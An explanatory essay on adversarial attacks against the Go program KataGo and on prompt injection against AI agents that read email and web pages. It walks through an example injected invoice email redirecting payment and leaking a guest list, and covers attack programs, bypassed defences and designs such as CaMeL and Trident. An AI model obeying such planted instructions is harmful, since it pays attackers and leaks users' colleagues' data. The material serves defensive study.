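In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

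In the attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. Suppose this takes three moves and the attacker needs five to capture the ring. KataGo can save the ring if it starts at once. If it plays elsewhere for three turns, the attacker needs only two more moves and captures the ring first.

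KataGo often plays elsewhere, although an amateur who saw the same position would capture the stones inside the ring. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

### Training the attacker

The attacker learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is a grey-box attack, because the attacker could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

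The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, which discovered the ring attack. This attacker also beat KataGo without the patch, winning 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

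The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A Go expert on the research team learned its method by studying its games, then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. Two other programs stronger than any person share the weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

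More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. With so few games, the difference between these two results could be due to chance, but the drop from 97 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

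The search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture, because the network misjudges the positions leading up to it. If each turn offers three plausible moves, looking 4 moves ahead means checking 81 sequences, and looking 12 moves ahead means checking 531,441. KataGo's search checks only some of these sequences, but it relies on the same faulty network to choose them.

### Training on hand-made positions

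In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested each of three defences against the original attack and against new attackers trained to beat the defended program.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but further training soon produced new attackers that could beat it. One of them won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits by capturing rings of a slightly different kind.

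Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it could normally take one back. But here Go's superko rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the work, KataGo's developer suggests the network had overgeneralised. The superko rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when the developer switched to a different version of the rule.

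In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues report in the full version of the paper that this worked against those two attackers. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. But a third attacker, which had learned to capture larger rings, won 56 per cent of games against the same network at 65,536 visits. This attacker was developed from an earlier one, and its extra training took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the May 2024 network.

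### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated this contest. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. This resembles adversarial training of image classifiers, but with whole games in place of altered pictures.

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, including the original one. But the attacker trained in the last round still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. It too learned to capture rings, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. They called it the atari attacker because it left many of its stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture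 them on the next move.

The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66 per cent of its games against the hardened one. This method therefore involved a trade-off between playing well and being robust, although Tseng and colleagues had argued that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind. Their claim may still be true of perfect play.

### Replacing the convolutional network

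KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Such a network might have trouble recognising that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

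The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

The table gives the main results for all three defences. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, and any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train its opponent.

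| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
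| Nine rounds | Last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Atari attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Atari attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The percentages for the vision transformer are large because its training was short and most of the attacker's computation had gone into the original attack on KataGo. They do not mean that the transformer was hard to attack. The attacker's further training took about three quarters as much computation as the transformer's own training.

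*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports more success with ResTNet, which alternates transformer layers with conventional ones. This design lowered an attacker's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues describe the test as using ring positions from the original attack, so it does not show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

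### What the defences gained

The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The May 2024 network lost 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, while the undefended network lost 72 per cent with about 150 times as much search. This comparison is only rough because the two networks faced different attackers.

The gain is clearer against the atari attacker. Its win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training did not seem to help the attacker. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at both settings. At 256 visits, though, the atari attacker learned to beat the hardened program faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one. The protection therefore depends on how much KataGo searches.

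Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks and for training methods that help the program learn more from each one.

None of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness, which says a program should not lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid. An amateur could have avoided the decisive mistake in almost every case.

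### Why rings?

In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu defends the theory that the network learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but fails for groups that form a loop. This could happen if each stone's count includes numbers passed on by its neighbours. A liberty can be passed to a given stone by only one route in a tree, but in a loop it can arrive from both sides and be counted twice, which would make the group look safer than it is.

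Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a specific fault by comparing the network's internal activity with and without the single stone that completed the ring. The activity differed clearly in a few parts of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same parts. This helps to locate the error but does not explain why the network learned it. Convolution cannot be the whole cause, because the vision transformer lost too.

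Self-play probably explains why the error survived until an outside opponent exposed it. Rings are rare in KataGo's games against itself, and both players use the same network, so neither can exploit the mistake.

The programs still failed after training on many rings, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer points out that rings differ in their size, the space they enclose, the condition of the stones inside, and the number of liberties on each side, among other things. Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. The network seems to require training on many of these combinations, while people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

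Another, more general explanation is that self-play, like domain randomisation, rewards good average results, so a weakness that rarely decides a game can survive training even if an attacker can exploit it in almost every game. The gift attack supports this explanation because it shows that rings were not KataGo's only weakness.

The evidence best supports a combination of rare examples and poor generalisation. It does not show whether the cause is self-play or neural networks in general, because all the programs tested used both. Two approaches might help to separate them: training against a varied population of opponents, and using methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, which have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues suggest both approaches for Go but did not test them.

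### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the March 2026 interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But Wu called the underlying problem unsolved, since some unusual combination of features can still make the network fail.

KataGo has changed considerably. Its training site lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, trained with outside help. In July, the developers released the first version to support transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. They also plan to use transformers for self-play.

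KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026, ending with *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no fix for the ring weakness and no test of it. Nobody appears to have independently tested the newer networks. The most recent KataGo network known to have faced a newly trained attacker dates from May 2024. Switching to transformers is unlikely to fix the weakness on its own, since Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer also lost to a ring attack.

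## AI agents that read text written by attackers

An AI agent that handles email reads whatever strangers send, so someone who wants to misuse it may need only its user's email address. That person can write anything in the email, whereas the opponents that beat KataGo could only make legal moves.

Suppose Jane, a manager, forwards a caterer's email with an invoice for a team event. A colleague asks an AI assistant to summarise the email, pay the invoice from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The email also contains a line, written by an attacker, that gives new bank details and asks for the guest list, including everyone's dietary needs. An unprotected assistant may pay the attacker and send them personal data about its user's colleagues. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a defence for such cases, uses a similar example.

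Prompt injection is an attempt to take over an agent's behaviour by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Accidental errors in tool outputs can also mislead an agent, but an attacker chooses the words and can try again if the attack fails. In *Trident*'s threat model, the attacker can put any text in emails, web pages and files, and knows how the defence works, but cannot change the model, its tools or the user's request.

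### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next. Software can add markers to show where the email begins and ends, but the markers are also tokens. Only the model's training makes it likely to treat the text between them as information rather than as instructions.

The software developer Simon Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. Willison writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in some text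 and treat other text only as data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel said much the same at a conference in June 2026.

Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's instructions from the text it reads would sometimes have to act on what an email says. "Tell Jane I'll be late" doesn't depend on the email, but with "pay the caterer's invoice" the email determines the amount, and with "do what Jane's email says" it determines the whole task. *Trident* points out that in that last case, no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

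Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, use a filter to detect them, or design the system so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions the agent takes.

### Training on attacks

To train an agent to resist injections, developers typically adapt adversarial training from images to text. They run an automated attack program against the agent, collect the injections that work, and reward the agent for continuing with the user's task when it encounters them.

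Training a model on a larger collection of attacks does not always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

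The two collections came from different programs, so this does not mean that adding examples to a collection makes an agent easier to hijack. A gap of 8 tasks in 40 could also be due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so both copies had probably become more resistant than the original model.

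The researchers suggest that once an attack program finds a successful trick, it keeps rewording it. An agent trained on thousands of these rewordings then learns to resist a few tricks but remains vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier attack programs are designed to achieve a high success rate with few queries, without explicitly seeking variety.

The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The team tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but programs that could rewrite an injection about 250 times still hijacked the agent on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. The extra caution did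 not stop the agent from doing legitimate work, as Qwen3-4B completed 60 of the 97 tasks before this training and 63 after it.

### Filters, warnings and guards

A filter, often another language model, can inspect the email before the agent reads it, or inspect each action before the agent carries it out. Willison objects that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is a failure by the standards of computer security. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed with probability

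1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

A filter that discards the whole email also discards the invoice, so the attack still prevents the user's task.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting their own attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90 per cent against most of the defences. A defence may also fail without such adaptation. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that many defences that first seemed effective later did poorly on other datasets and attacks.

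*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations on a simpler problem than email. A chatbot had three secrets in its instructions, and the user was an automated attacker that sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. The table shows how long seven of the configurations lasted.

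| Defence | First serious leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's messages | Round 84 |
| Stated priorities among instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | Round 277 |
| Filter on the chatbot's replies | None |
| All of these together | None |

One of the other two configurations had no defences and failed at once. The other had every defence except the filter on replies, and allowed 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks.

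The filter on replies is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing part of the secret instructions. Alone or with the other defences, it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers tested for leaks in nearly the same way, by searching for the exact text, so both the filter and the test could have missed a secret in another form. Some of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends. Still, the comparison shows the advantage of a fixed check outside the model, which works the same way whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do.

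*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the problem of an agent reading untrusted material. The benchmark contains 360 web pages with misleading pop-ups, based on ten real websites. It tests detectors that examine the page, guards that compare each action with the user's task, and warnings or examples in the agent's prompt. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a page for up to ten rounds.

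An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final action, such as downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm. The success rate averaged 91.87 per cent across 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99 per cent across 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. All of these defences depend on recognising an attack, and none limits in advance what the agent may do.

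### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does not try to make the model resist injections. It limits what an injection can achieve.

The design builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The DeepMind researchers found that if the quarantined model extracts an account number from the email, the attacker can still make it return the wrong one, and the privileged model would use that number without reading the injection.

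CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. It could handle the caterer's invoice like this:

1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. **Read.** When the program needs a fact from the email, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as a number for the amount.
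3. **Label.** The software that runs the program labels each value with its source. The email is untrusted, so the account number is untrusted too, as is anything the program calculates from it.
4. **Check.** Before each action, fixed rules examine the labels. Showing the user a summary is always allowed, but a payment may require an account number from a trusted source. If the number is untrusted, the system refuses or asks the user.

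A simplified program for the task might be

```
email = get_forwarded_email(sender="Jane")
show_user(ask_reader("Summarise this email", email))
bill = ask_reader("Find the account and the amount", email)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
send_email(to="Jane", text="The invoice is paid")
```

The request for the guest list fails because the program has no line that sends a guest list, and the email arrives too late to add one. The quarantined model may well return the attacker's false bank account number, but the number is labeled untrusted, so the rule stops the payment.

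The rule would stop the payment even if the email were genuine, because the account number would still come from the email. A better program would look up the caterer's account number in the company's own records. The amount would still come from the email, so the company would also need a rule about amounts, such as an upper limit.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much each part of the design contributes. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo's banking section, the attack needs an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 need the labels and rules, or some other protection.

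### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL's protection works even if the model fails to recognise an attack, because ordinary software runs the program and checks the rules. An injection cannot add a new kind of action to a finished program or send untrusted data where the rules forbid it, however persuasive its wording. This is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate in a test, but it has limits.

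False claims in the text can still mislead the quarantined model, so its summary may be wrong. CaMeL controls where the summary goes but does not check whether it is true.

If the user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file, the plan has to depend on the file. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules on such a task, the privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. This gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL was designed to remove. Two injections succeeded in the CaMeL team's own tests. One was a similar case, which the team considers outside its threat model. The other counted as a success only because quoting a hotel review word for word triggered the benchmark's automatic check.

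**Leaks of information.** A program can reveal a secret by whether it takes a certain step, even if no secret text leaves the system. CaMeL tracks some of these leaks, but Garby and colleagues found two that it misses. They also note that there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound, and its designers acknowledge that such a proof is important further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse, and recommends a language designed for security.

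People have to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users have to approve the exceptions. Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start to approve everything. He mentions that the security expert Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

### The cost in usefulness

The CaMeL team wrote that its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this for security but not for usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the rules halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed, to 37.5 per cent.

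CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per AgentDojo run with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without a defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. On 17 tasks, the adapted design generated about 35 times as much text as an undefended agent.

These researchers were all presenting their own systems and may not have got the best possible results from CaMeL. But their findings agree on the direction of the effect, and *Trident* helps to explain it. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to decide what to do next based on what it has read. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to the untrusted text. For example, the caterer's email might contain several requests, and the user might want the agent to deal with all of them.

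The table compares results on both benchmarks for two models from 2025. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed under attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two systems can ask the user to approve an action, and their figures are for a user who always agrees.

| System | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject, Sonnet 4.5 |
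|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9 / 34.1 | 86.8 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 68.1 | 58.9 / 12.9 |
| CaMeL | 46.4 / 0.0 | 50.8 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 0.0 |
| FIDES, with approvals | 46.0 / 3.1 | 83.9 / 0.0 | 36.6 / 6.5 | 75.2 / 6.0 |
| Trident | 64.0 / 0.1 | 82.4 / 0.0 | 54.2 / 4.1 | 64.4 / 3.4 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than one in ten ReplanInject tasks. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a rule blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though the action contained nothing from the attacker.

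Trident lets the agent revise its plan but limits how much information the planning model gets from the email. The planning model can send a separate reading model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "Does the email contain an invoice?" Another model writes the rules from the user's request before anything reads the email. Ordinary software checks every action and counts the bits that reach the planning model. If the limit is *n* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^*n* courses of action when everything else stays the same, so three yes-or-no answers allow at most eight.

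In practice this limit is too loose to give much protection. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits, which allows about 17 million courses of action. *Trident* acknowledges that the budgets never took effect in its main tests, and attributes the results to the rules, the user's review and hiding the text.

The user's review matters because no attack on ReplanInject succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident asked for approval about once per run, and only 6 to 9 per cent of the requests showed such an action. Most users would therefore approve many harmless requests before they saw a dangerous one, and may get into the habit of approving everything.

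FIDES, which also labels data and hides it from the planning model, completed more ReplanInject tasks than Trident with Sonnet 4.5, but asked for approval more often. Untrusted text should not influence the rules, as Progent shows. It updates the agent's permissions after reading tool outputs, so an injection can widen them. When the user approved every update, between 7.0 and 41.8 per cent of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

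### Is trained resistance enough?

The AgentDojo results for Sonnet 4.5 support the objection that strict designs can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes without stopping more attacks. With no added defence, the model resisted all 909 attacks and completed 86.8 per cent of the tasks. With CaMeL, it completed 50.8 per cent.

Newer models have improved further, according to their developers. Anthropic reports that, within agent safety, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved most at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder gives some of the figures. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has published browser tests of Opus 4.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rows below come from different tests, so they do not show progress from one model to the next.

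| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, attacker with 100 attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | – |
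| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in tools and content | 3.77% | – |

Indirect attacks, the kind that matter for email, were much more dangerous for GPT-5.6 Sol than attacks that arrived directly through chat, where it failed on only about 0.05 per cent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

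In the two rows for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the attack success rate rises from 17.8 per cent after one attempt to about 79 per cent after 200, so the single-attempt rate alone understates the danger. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79 per cent. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently while remaining vulnerable to others, and extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent would exaggerate the danger.

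The same uncertainty applies to Opus 5. If attempts are independent, a 2.0 per cent success rate after 15 attempts equals 0.13 per cent per attempt, and an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed 74 per cent of the time. The true figure may be far lower, but a test with 15 attempts is too short to show whether it is. An attacker can also target many people instead of one. If the 2.0 per cent rate held for real email, sending 15 messages to each of 10,000 users would hijack about 200 assistants.

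Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that was vulnerable in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo, but 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on ReplanInject, where the injections are part of text that the agent has to act on. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) adds that many tests are small, purely simulated or limited to a few channels.

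Trained resistance is therefore probably enough when a successful attack would do little harm or the user could easily undo it. A newer model that summarises email and drafts replies for its user to check gains little from a defence that blocks half of its work. Strict rules are most justified for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, because the attacker can retry and needs to succeed only once.

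These actions are often few, so an agent does not have to be strict about everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends making agents somewhat less general to make them more secure. Willison also warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Fogel thinks this warning helps but is not a complete defence, since some attacks work with only two of the three.

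The company could let a well-trained model read and summarise the invoice email freely, and have ordinary software allow payments only to suppliers on file and only up to $5,000. An injection might still inflate the bill, but the money would go to the caterer, who could return it. The rule would block few legitimate payments, because most invoices come from suppliers the company already knows. The company would need a similar rule for sending the guest list to an outside address.
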